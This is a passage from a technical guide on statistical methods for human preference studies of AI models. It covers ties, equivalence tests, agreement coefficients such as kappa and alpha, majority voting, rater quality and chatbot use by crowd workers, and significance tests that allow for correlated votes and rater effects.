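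A paper that claims a metric disagrees with people should therefore explain how it handled ties. If the invented team's metric always scores one output in a pair higher than the other, it can match at most 120 of the 150 votes, or 80%, when ties count, because the other 30 votes are ties. The mismatch on those 30 might only reflect differences too small for the raters to notice.

### Testing whether two models are equal

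A non-significant result can't support a claim that two models are equal, because "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable" (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 2026).

In *equivalence testing*, the team needs evidence that two models are practically equal, rather than that they differ. No study can show that they are exactly equal, so the team first chooses a range of win rates that it considers practically equal, such as 45% to 55%. It then runs *two one-sided tests* (TOST), one of whether the true win rate is above 45% and the other of whether it is below 55%. The team can claim equivalence only if both are significant at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

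If the models really are equal and the range extends a distance *m* on either side of 50%, the number of independent decisive votes needed for 80% power is

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² / (4*m*²) = 2.14 / *m*²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% one-sided tests. The 1.28 corresponds to a 10% chance of failure on each side, because the observed win rate has to stay away from both limits.

A team offering a faster or cheaper model may only need to show that it isn't much worse. This is a *non-inferiority* claim and requires just the first of the two tests, so it takes fewer votes:

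| Acceptable range | Votes to show equivalence | Votes to show only that the model isn't below the range |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 856 | 618 |
| 40% to 60% | 214 | 155 |
| 35% to 65% | 95 | 69 |

Showing that two equal models have a win rate within 45% to 55% therefore takes about 860 decisive votes. If one model's true win rate is 52%, it takes about 1,700. If a fifth of votes are ties and each prompt gets one vote, collecting 860 decisive votes requires about 1,070 prompts. With its 120 decisive votes, the invented study could show with 80% power only that two equal models have a win rate within about 37% to 63%.

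Whether two models count as equal depends heavily on the range of differences treated as equivalent. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes to this range could greatly change how many comparisons counted as equivalent. A team running a study should therefore choose the range before collecting votes and explain why differences within it don't matter. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of its scores, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points.

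Two models can even be both significantly different and equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small audio model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, excluded zero but fell within the chosen range of ±0.25, so the paper called the models equivalent. With a range of ±0.2, they would have failed the equivalence test.

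Equivalence tests are also easier to pass when raters are careless, a weakness that ordinary tests don't share. People who click at random will split evenly between any two models, so 860 random votes would usually "show" that a good model and a terrible one are equivalent. A team can guard against this by including a third model known to be worse. If raters don't clearly prefer the other two models to this one, their failure to distinguish those two is little evidence that they are equivalent.

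### Parity with a stronger model or with people

Nishida's raters split 48 to 49 on style between DeltaStyle's main method and the slower FastBlend, with 23 ties. Even if all these votes were independent, the 90% interval for the win rate with ties dropped would run from about 41% to 58%. That would support a claim of equivalence within 40% to 60%, but despite the nearly even split, the interval is too wide to support one within 45% to 55%.

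Claims that a model matches human work often rely on the share of comparisons in which its output was preferred or tied. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts compared AI and human work on 220 tasks without knowing which was which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1's output was as good as or better than the experts' 47.6% of the time, and described leading models as approaching parity. But that means the human work won the other 52.4% outright. Two equally good sources would each score above 50% on this measure if there were any ties. Newer models have reached about 74%, so the experts won about 26% outright. A model with that result won more often than the experts unless ties made up nearly half of all comparisons.

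According to Epoch AI, the GDPval leaderboard reports both the win rate and the combined rate of wins and ties, so readers can work out the share of ties. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses only the combined rate and counts a task as a success if an LLM judge finds the AI's work at least as good as the expert's. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often AI could replace the expert's work without loss of quality, provided the judge can tell when the AI's work is worse.

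The number of tasks also limits parity claims. If an AI equals the experts, a study with one decisive vote on each of 220 tasks has an 80% chance of showing that the AI wins more than about 42% of the time. Having more experts judge each task helps only up to a point, because their votes on the same task are correlated. The choice of experts also matters and has been central to disputes over whether machine translation has reached human parity.

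## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Three raters judged each prompt in the invented study, so the team can check how often raters agreed. *Raw agreement* is how often two raters give the same answer about the same pair of outputs. Suppose it was 66%, counting only decisive votes. Two people choosing at random between two images would agree half the time, so the raters agreed somewhat more often than they would have by guessing. On prompts with three decisive votes, 66% agreement means the raters were unanimous about half the time and split two to one on the rest.

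Papers often present agreement between raters as evidence that the result is reliable. Low agreement can be a sign of confusing instructions or careless raters, but it is weak evidence about whether the study picked the better model.

### Correcting for chance

An *agreement coefficient* removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

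A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. *Cohen's kappa* compares two raters and uses how often each one chooses each option. If one chooses the new model 70% of the time and the other 55%, they would agree by chance on 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45, or 52% of pairs. *Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two raters and uses the overall share of votes for each option. *Krippendorff's alpha* also uses overall shares, but it allows for missing votes and can treat a 4 and a 5 on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. With two options and more than a few dozen votes, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

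The coefficient also depends on how the team records the votes. If it records which model won, the shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, and chance agreement is 0.625² + 0.375², or 53.1%. The coefficient is (0.66 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.27. If it records whether the left or the right image won, and each model appeared equally often on each side, each answer gets about half the votes, so chance agreement is about 50% and the coefficient is about 0.32.

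Both figures describe the same votes. When raters agree because they all tend to like the new model, that agreement raises the coefficient if the team codes votes by side, but not if it codes them by model. The coefficient by model also estimates ρ, the correlation between votes on the same prompt. Extra raters add less information when ρ is higher.

### Lopsided results and verbal labels

When votes are coded by the model they favor, a clearer win can lower the agreement coefficient even if raters agree just as often. If the new model had won 75% of votes with the same 66% agreement, chance agreement would be 62.5% and the coefficient only 0.09.

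Kappa becomes useless when nearly all ratings fall into one category. Two raters checked question-and-answer pairs for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical test in Bangla, and each approved 95% of them. They gave the same verdict on 90.4% of pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one answer dominates, chance agreement is so close to observed agreement that a small change in either can change kappa greatly. The effect also appears in less extreme data. Three people judged search results for *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a system that finds engineering drawings. One pair of raters agreed on 77.2% of items and had a kappa of 0.36, while another agreed on 76.7% and had a kappa of 0.51.

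Some researchers therefore use coefficients that depend less on how often each answer occurs. *RupeeBias* (2026) reports one called PABAK, which assumes that all *k* possible answers are equally likely by chance:

PABAK = (*k* × observed agreement − 1) / (*k* − 1)

With two answers and 66% agreement, PABAK is 0.32, the same as coding by side gives. For the medical pairs it was 0.81, and Gwet's AC1, another alternative, was 0.89. Both are much higher than −0.011, but *BanTMedQA* sensibly doesn't claim high agreement beyond chance, since two people who approved 95% of pairs without reading them would have matched just as often. Publishing raw agreement and the share of each answer next to the coefficient lets readers see whether one answer was so common that raters would often match by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) includes raw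 agreement for this reason.

Papers usually add a verbal label from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, coefficients from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary, and authors don't apply them consistently. *BLUEPRINT* uses "moderate" for 0.40, Chen and colleagues use it for 0.525 in their study of interactive pages, and *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) uses it for 0.696. In that last paper, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models on one attribute but had a kappa of 0.00, which is "slight" agreement at best on the scale.

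### Agreeing about pairs and agreeing about models

An agreement coefficient measures whether raters agree about individual pairs of outputs. The study's conclusion is about the models, so readers also need to know whether another panel of raters would rank the models the same way. Riley and colleagues used this standard to compare designs for translation studies.

Raters can agree on individual pairs no more often than chance even when nearly every panel would pick the same model as better. Suppose every vote has a 60% chance of going to the new model, whatever the prompt and whoever the rater. Two raters then agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52% of pairs. This is the agreement expected by chance when the team codes votes by model, so kappa is zero. Yet in a study with 1,000 such votes, the new model's win rate would almost always fall between 57% and 63%, so nearly any panel would rank it first.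 The disagreements between raters favour neither model, so they average out over many votes.

Raters can also agree perfectly even when the study's result is unreliable. If three raters agree on all 50 pairs, kappa is 1, but their 150 votes contain only 50 separate judgments. If those judgments split 31–19, a new set of prompts could reverse the result.

Nor does agreement reveal how close the contest is. Take 120 decisive votes on 50 prompts with a kappa of 0.27. If the new model's true win rate is 62.5%, raw agreement will be about 66%, and the new model will come out ahead in about 99% of repeat studies of the same size. If its true win rate is 51%, raw agreement will still be about 64%, but the new model will lead in only about 57% of repeats. (This ignores differences between panels, which would make repeats less stable.)

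Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, make a related point about studies that average several ratings per item. Such studies often report the reliability of a single rating, which understates the reliability of the average. A standard formula gives the expected correlation between the average of *k* ratings and the average of *k* other people's ratings of the same items:

*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

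If a single rating has a reliability of ρ = 0.27, the average rating has a reliability of 0.53 with three raters and 0.79 with ten. Raters who share an opinion can also appear to disagree because some score more harshly than others. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that single crowd ratings were unstable, but that a consistent signal appeared after the analysis accounted for each rater's habits.

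Research on search engines provides the best evidence that raters who agree only weakly can still produce a stable ranking. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight specialists rejudge which passages answered the queries in a widely used test. The old and new judgments had an overlap of only 0.15, but the two resulting rankings of search systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.897, so about 95% of pairs of systems kept their order. An older study by Ellen Voorhees found much the same, with an overlap of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.890.

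Some systems still dropped considerably under the new judges. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same test had fitted some systems to the original judges' opinions. A high correlation between two whole rankings therefore doesn't guarantee that they agree on the order of two particular systems, and a paper comparing a new model with one baseline can report only that order.

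*STABLEVAL* (2026) defines a ranking as stable if it stays the same when different subsets of the raters do the judging. A small study can check whether its result depends on one person by leaving out one rater at a time, recalculating the win rate, and seeing if the winner changes.

### WorldJen as an example

*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) compared six video generators on 50 prompts, which gave 750 pairs of videos. Seven raters cast 2,696 votes. They didn't know which model had made which video, had to watch for ten seconds before voting and couldn't declare a tie.

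The raters agreed 66.9% of the time, and alpha was 0.273, which the paper labels "fair". If the choices were coded by side, 66.9% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.34. The reported alpha may be lower because the choices were coded by model, or because it was averaged over pairs of raters who had judged different numbers of videos.

Despite the weak agreement, the ratings divide the models into three tiers. Veo 3.1 Fast (1,614 points) and Kling v2.6 Pro (1,572) are at the top. Wan v2.2 A14B (1,518), LTX-2 (1,479) and Hunyuan v1.5 (1,462) are in the middle, and the small Wan 2.1 1.3B (1,355) is last. The scores imply that raters would prefer Veo to Wan 2.1 about 82% of the time, but LTX-2 to Hunyuan only 52% of the time. Inbasekar and colleagues treat the order within each tier as unresolved.

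Even the boundary between the top and middle tiers is less certain than it looks. Kling's lead over Wan v2.2 corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. The paper reports a margin of about 20 points either way for each rating, calculated by resampling individual votes as if they were independent. But three people, including one of the paper's authors, cast 2,250 of the 2,696 votes. Three different raters might have put Wan v2.2 level with Kling, though they would be much less likely to move the last model out of last place.

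### When disagreement is a matter of taste

The author who rated the videos went through all 750 pairs twice and chose the same video on 673 of them, or 89.7%. If every rater were that consistent and they all had the same preferences, any two of them would also agree about 90% of the time, but they agreed on 66.9% of pairs. If all seven made random slips equally often, two raters' settled preferences would have to differ on about 29% of pairs. Most of the disagreement would then come from differences in taste or in how raters read the question, rather than from inattention. However, this calculation takes its rate of slips from one unusually involved rater, and the others may have been less consistent.

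In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), individual raters were consistent but disagreed with each other, especially about the meaning of responses. They scored pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated score differed from the original by more than one point. Scores by different people correlated at 0.688 for the form of the responses but at only 0.445 for their meaning.

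Experts can disagree for the same reason. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five people with advanced degrees to rank AI-written research reports in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Two experts gave the same answer on 55.0% of pairs, with ties allowed. The experts' separate scores for relevance, coverage and citations help explain the disagreement. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims.

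How a paper counts ties can change its agreement figure considerably. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement between experts rises from 55% to 82.9% if a tie against a win earns half credit. That can't be right, because half credit on all of the other 45% of pairs would raise it only to 77.5%. The published figure would fit full credit, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and that on another 28% one chose a winner and the other called a tie. The experts also agreed more when the researchers looked only at three systems of clearly different quality, so low agreement can simply mean that the models are close in quality.

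A team that repeats some pairs to check for position bias can also use them to find out why its raters disagree. Raters who contradict themselves are guessing or not paying attention, and clearer questions may help. If raters answer consistently but disagree with each other, more instructions may only hide a real difference in what users prefer. The team should then report the win rate for each rater or group of raters.

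### What majority voting hides

Many studies combine the votes on each prompt into a single winner. Chen and colleagues did this with three raters per query, and their 84% is the share of queries on which the majority preferred the interactive page. A majority needs only two of three votes, so as few as 56% of the individual votes could have favored the interactive page. The true share was probably well above this minimum, since the raters agreed fairly often, but readers can't calculate it from the 84% alone.

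Majority voting usually makes a lead look larger. If every vote has a 60% chance of going to the new model, the majority of three raters will favour it on about 65% of prompts. With 15 raters, the figure rises to 79%, even though individual raters are no more likely to prefer the model. Majority win rates from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

Majority decisions can hide a consistent minority preference. Suppose two of three raters always prefer vivid images and the third always prefers muted ones. If the new model's images are always more vivid than the baseline's, the new model wins 67% of votes and 100% of majority decisions. A reader who saw only the second figure could conclude that no rater prefers the baseline.

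Taking the majority vote is reasonable when each question has a correct answer, such as whether an image contains three cups, because it cancels occasional mistakes. For preferences, the share of all votes is easier to interpret, and one more line can report how many prompts had unanimous votes and how many had split votes.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

High agreement doesn't rule out a mistake that all the raters share. If all three raters in the invented study chose the more saturated image when asked which looked more realistic, kappa could be close to 1 and the conclusion about realism could still be false. The crowd workers in Hosking's study shared such a bias. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most.

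Hwang and colleagues may have biased all their raters in the same way when they converted every report to the same format, which they did so that no system would benefit from its layout. The experts tended to rank reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automated score did, and the researchers suspect that the new format was partly responsible. The discrepancy remained when they analyzed only the pairs on which the experts agreed. Because the experts had all seen the same reformatted reports, their agreement couldn't show whether the content or the formatting had lowered their rankings.

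### Better questions and stricter filters

In 2023, Otani and colleagues examined how far researchers could improve agreement between raters of generated images. They first surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image models, 17 of which used only automated metrics. Of the 20 with a human study, 18 gave the number of images, 11 gave the number of raters, and four gave the number of ratings per image. None of the 20 reported agreement between raters.

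The team then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to rate 100 real photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion on five-point scales. One version of the form asked about general quality and used general labels. The other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and gave more detailed descriptions of how much of the text the image matched. This more concrete version raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism (called "fidelity" in the paper) and from 0.07 to 0.26 for the match between image and text.

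The improvement in agreement on realism may not be due to wording alone. "Is this a real photo?" is a different question from "Is this a good image?", and raters can agree on it more easily when half the images are real photographs.

With the concrete form, the researchers also varied which workers could take part:

| Workers admitted | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match to text | Median time | Realism of generated images | Realism of real photos |
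|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5,000 tasks, 99% approved | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Also passed a short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Holders of the site's "Masters" badge | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least selective filter admitted workers who hurried and gave generated images much higher scores. This halved the gap between real and generated images, from 1.93 points among the Masters to 0.97, though all four groups still rated the real photographs higher. Careless raters would do more harm in a comparison of two similar models, where a smaller gap is easier to miss.

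Otani and colleagues then collected ratings of four image generators on three sets of prompts. Alpha for realism was 0.41 on everyday captions but 0.13 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. They attribute the drop to the difficulty. Another likely cause is that the everyday set included real photographs, which nearly everyone rated highly, and DrawBench had none, since agreement coefficients rise when the items differ more. The realism ranking was still the same on all three sets, with Stable Diffusion first and LAFITE last.

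Small samples were a greater threat to the ranking. When the researchers repeatedly drew subsets from 1,000 captions, the order of the models often changed in the small subsets. They write in the survey section that a stable ranking takes more than 500 samples, but in describing the experiment they give the figure as more than 100 prompts. The two figures would be consistent if "samples" means images, since four models and a real photograph for each of 100 prompts make 500 images. Using few ratings per image could also change the order. In a test with 13 captions and 60 ratings per image, small subsets of the ratings sometimes put Stable Diffusion ahead of the real photographs on how well the image matched the text.

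The paper also suggests removing raters afterwards if they agree poorly with the others. This always raises agreement, but it can remove people with minority tastes along with the careless ones. Excluding raters who fail questions with a known answer is safer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical responses for this purpose.

### What training changes

In their 2024 text-to-video protocol study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could make laboratory recruits as useful as experienced crowd workers. Three groups compared videos from five models: Masters from Mechanical Turk, recruits with training, and recruits without it. Each group had five raters per pair. The training explained each criterion and gave worked examples.

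| Criterion | Alpha, crowd with untrained recruits | Alpha, crowd with trained recruits | Alpha within the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.185 | 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Match to the text | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Ethical robustness | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Overall preference | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.297 |

The trained recruits ranked the five models in the same order as the crowd, but the untrained recruits didn't. In this case, low agreement did go with a different ranking. The researchers conclude that the untrained group had misread the criteria. Averaging more votes wouldn't have helped, because their errors were systematic.

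But the crowd workers had received the same training, so the trained recruits may have matched them because both groups had learned the researchers' definitions. The study had no independent standard to show that those definitions led to better judgments. Training even raised agreement on overall preference, which has no right answer. For that rating, the instructions told raters to consider the five other criteria as well as their own taste.

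Training raters suits criteria that researchers can define, such as whether a video shows the objects in the prompt. A team that wants to know what untrained users like should explain the task to raters but not train them in how to judge.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters recruited online may now use a chatbot to answer for them. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how often workers use ChatGPT for studies on Prolific, the platform Nishida used. They matched 712,930 study submissions with the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers, all weekly ChatGPT users who had volunteered their data. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of submissions, and the share didn't grow between December 2022 and February 2026. The study didn't count help from other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, but workers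 who rarely use ChatGPT probably get less help than those in the study.

At that rate, AI help can move a win rate by at most about one point. The risk is greater for a small panel, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If one of three raters is one of those workers, up to a third of the votes may come from a chatbot.

An average rate of suspected AI use can obscure large differences between platforms. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025, admitting only American workers with over 98% of their past work approved. They suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, judging mainly by whether people copied questions and pasted in answers. The study didn't test Mechanical Turk's Masters badge, but its results are a strong reason not to rely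 on screening advice from 2023.

Raters' use of AI could also make a study look more reliable. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were more alike than human ones. Raters who all consulted the same chatbot would tend to agree, but their votes would reflect the chatbot's preferences.

Screening helps only partly. Suspected AI use fell from four in 50 to none when Prolific workers were asked not to use AI, but chance could explain the difference. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly, since at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A comprehension question was more informative. Of the suspected AI users, 67.4% got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots answer such questions easily, so the suspected AI users who got it wrong had probably clicked through without reading it.

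Fast completion is a less reliable sign of AI use than many researchers think. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written answers in their own crowdsourced data. Nearly two-thirds of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a clue. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes versus six), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

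Most of these checks look for pasted text, so they don't cover preference votes, which raters cast by clicking. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't examine. A team can ask raters to explain a few of their votes, which gives it some text to check. Even a trivial open question can help. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

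Researchers also have to decide what to do with suspicious votes. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 57% excluded at least some of them and 14% kept some without any special treatment. Either choice can change a close result, so a team should choose its rule before it knows which model the suspicious votes favour.

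## Testing the result

The hypothetical team reported 75 votes against 45 but no significance test. The usual test gives a p-value of about 0.006, which looks like strong evidence. Allowing for correlated votes and one-sided placement can raise the p-value to 0.17.

### From 0.006 to 0.17

The *sign test* ignores ties and treats every decisive vote as a coin toss. If the models are equal, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 75–45, in either direction, is

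*p* = 2 × [C(120, 75) + C(120, 76) + … + C(120, 120)] / 2^120 = 0.008

where C(120, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* votes out of 120. A quick approximation divides the lead by the square root of the number of votes:

*z* = (75 − 45) / √(75 + 45) = 2.74

A normal distribution produces a value this far from zero 0.6% of the time. A team should report the exact p-value, but the approximation makes the corrections easier to follow.

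The sign test assumes independent votes, but the team collected up to three on each prompt. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between votes on the same prompt, the design effect is 1.42. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.42, or 1.19, so *z* falls to 2.30 and the p-value rises to 0.02.

If the team always showed its own images on the left and raters had the 55% left preference from the earlier example, two equal models would split the votes 66–54. The new model is then 9 votes above expectation instead of 15. The standard error is √(120 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 1.42), or 6.5 votes, which gives a *z* of 1.39.

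| Analysis | Invented assumption | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test (approximate) | None beyond the vote counts | 2.74 | 0.006 |
| Allowing for correlated votes | ρ = 0.3 | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| Also correcting for placement | New model always on the left, 55% left preference | 1.39 | 0.17 |

The conclusion is much more sensitive to which side the new model appears on than to the correlation ρ. If the sides are balanced, the result stays significant unless ρ is above about 0.68. If the new model is always on the left and ρ is 0.3, a 52% preference for the left side is enough to raise the p-value to 0.053.

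### One score per prompt

A team that knows which prompt each vote was for doesn't have to guess ρ. It can reduce the votes on each prompt to a single score and test the 50 scores, which are independent if different people judged each prompt. Suppose that the new model's lead on each prompt, in votes, was as follows:

| Lead | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 9 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

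The new model leads on 29 prompts and the baseline on 15. An exact sign test on these 44 prompts gives a p-value of 0.049. A *t-test*, which compares an average with its standard error, also uses the size of each lead. The average lead is 0.6 votes with a standard error of 0.26, so *t* is 2.32 and the p-value is 0.025, close to the 0.02 from the design effect.

Research on medical trials supports this simple approach. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials that assign whole groups of patients, such as clinics, to a treatment. With 8 to 30 groups and a yes-or-no outcome, giving each group one equally weighted score kept the false-positive rate acceptable in over 97% of scenarios. The groups averaged at least ten patients, far more than three votes, so the comparison with a preference study isn't exact.

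### Resampling the prompts

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own data. To bootstrap over prompts, the team draws 50 prompts at random from its 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the votes on each prompt it draws. It calculates the win rate, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. For the prompts in the table, this gives an interval of about 52% to 73%. Drawing individual votes instead would give about 54% to 71%, which is too narrow because it treats the votes as independent.

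The bootstrap is useful for results that have no simple formula, such as a ranking of six models, but its intervals tend to be too narrow in small studies. Arawjo (2026) simulated small AI evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items.

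Intervals based on the normal distribution have a similar weakness. The textbook formula is

win rate ± 1.96 × √(win rate × (1 − win rate) / *n*)

After a 10–0 result, this gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty after only ten votes. After 9–1, it runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations. With 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The paper recommends either Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. For a 10–0 result, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

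The textbook formula has a smaller error when win rates are near 50%, and ignoring correlation is usually the bigger mistake there. The ordinary Wilson interval also assumes independence. In simulations where questions came in related groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) offers a simpler solution. It takes the equivalent number of independent observations, reduces it further to allow for having few groups, and puts the result into the Wilson formula. In simulations with 5 to 50 people who each wrote several texts, the intervals had approximately correct coverage. For the invented study, the interval is about 52% to 72%.

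Anglin's results also show that the bootstrap is riskiest when a few people each contribute many texts. With about three texts per person, a bootstrap over people came close to 95% coverage after Anglin added one imaginary person with one success and one failure. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, coverage without the imaginary person was below 90%. A study with fifty prompts and three votes on each resembles the first case, while a study with a few raters who each cast dozens of votes resembles the second.

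### Including the raters

Grouping votes by prompt is enough if a different person casts every vote. If the same people judge many prompts, their votes are also correlated through their tastes. A *mixed-effects logistic regression* can account for both kinds of correlation:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β + *u* + *v* + *b* × *side*

Here β is a typical rater's preference for the new model on a typical prompt. The term *u* differs for each prompt and *v* for each rater. The regression treats both as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. *Side* is 1 when the new model is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, so *b* captures position bias if the team varied the sides. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) also lets position bias differ between listeners.

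*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much the rater term can matter. Seven students compared 20 pairs of short stories by GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, and GPT-4o. GPT-5 won 62.9% of the 140 votes, almost the same as in the invented study. A sign test on those votes would give a p-value of about 0.003. When the researchers resampled the story pairs, GPT-5 came out ahead almost every time. But the 95% interval from their mixed-effects regression ran from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes 50%.

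The interval is wide because the readers had different tastes. In the regression, GPT-5's win rate varied considerably between readers but not measurably between story pairs. The estimates imply that a reader one standard deviation less favourable to GPT-5 than average would choose GPT-5's story only about 45% of the time. The researchers made 18 such comparisons, covering three pairs of models and six criteria. Resampling story pairs gave ten intervals that excluded 50%, while resampling readers gave five, as did the regression.

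The invented ρ of 0.3 may therefore lead a team to focus on the wrong source of correlation. In the story study, the correlation between votes on the same pair was only 0.03 for overall preference. A team that corrects only for prompts can still greatly overstate its evidence if a handful of people cast all the votes.

### When there are only three raters

Data from three people can't show much about raters in general, whichever regression is used. Suppose again that three people each cast 40 of the 120 decisive votes and chose the new model 21, 25 and 29 times. A t-test on their three win rates gives a p-value of 0.16, even without correction for placement. A sign test on three raters can't reach significance, because when all three prefer the same model, the p-value is still 2/2³, or 0.25. Even if all raters agree, the test needs at least six of them to give a p-value below 0.05.

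More elaborate methods run into the same limit. The *wild cluster bootstrap* creates artificial datasets by randomly flipping the sign of each group's deviations from the model. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that the usual version has only 2^*G* possible samples for *G* groups, so three raters give eight. Another common method, *cluster-robust standard errors*, estimates uncertainty from how much the groups differ. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) reports one simulation with four groups in which a test of this kind with a nominal 5% error rate gave false positives about 30% of the time.

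Mixed-effects models are more reliable, but they also need a correction when there are few groups. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports false-positive rates of about 8.5% for uncorrected models with six groups, compared with 18.5% for another method, generalised estimating equations. With three raters, a regression may also estimate the variation between them as exactly zero, a result called a *singular fit*. It then treats three people with different tastes as interchangeable, which makes the interval too narrow.

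Ecologists have debated whether to use mixed-effects models when there are only a few groups. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simple simulations that having fewer than five groups did little harm to estimates of the main effect, but the variation between groups was hard to estimate. This is less reassuring for a preference study, where the main effect itself varies between raters. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated a closer equivalent, in which the effect of temperature on plant height varied across two to eight mountains. They recommend starting with a mixed-effects model and, if the fit is singular, estimating a separate fixed effect for each group.

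For a preference study, this means estimating a separate preference for each of the three raters, which limits the conclusion to those three people.

The same problem arises with countries. *PLURAL* (2026) compared its model with a baseline using raters from India, Brazil and Japan, and included participants, questions and countries as random effects. Its overall figure of 66% depends on using only three countries to estimate how much countries vary. The separate figures of 72% for India, 58% for Brazil and 71% for Japan are easier to interpret, because each applies only to the country where it was measured.

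### Graded preferences

Some studies ask raters how much better an output is, for instance on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". An *ordinal* model avoids the assumption, made when averaging ratings, that the steps are equally large. It supposes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide this scale into the available answers. The probability of answer *i* is

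*P*(*i*) = Φ(τᵢ − η) − Φ(τᵢ₋₁ − η)

where η depends on the model, the rater and the item, the τ values are the thresholds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The thresholds can be any distance apart.

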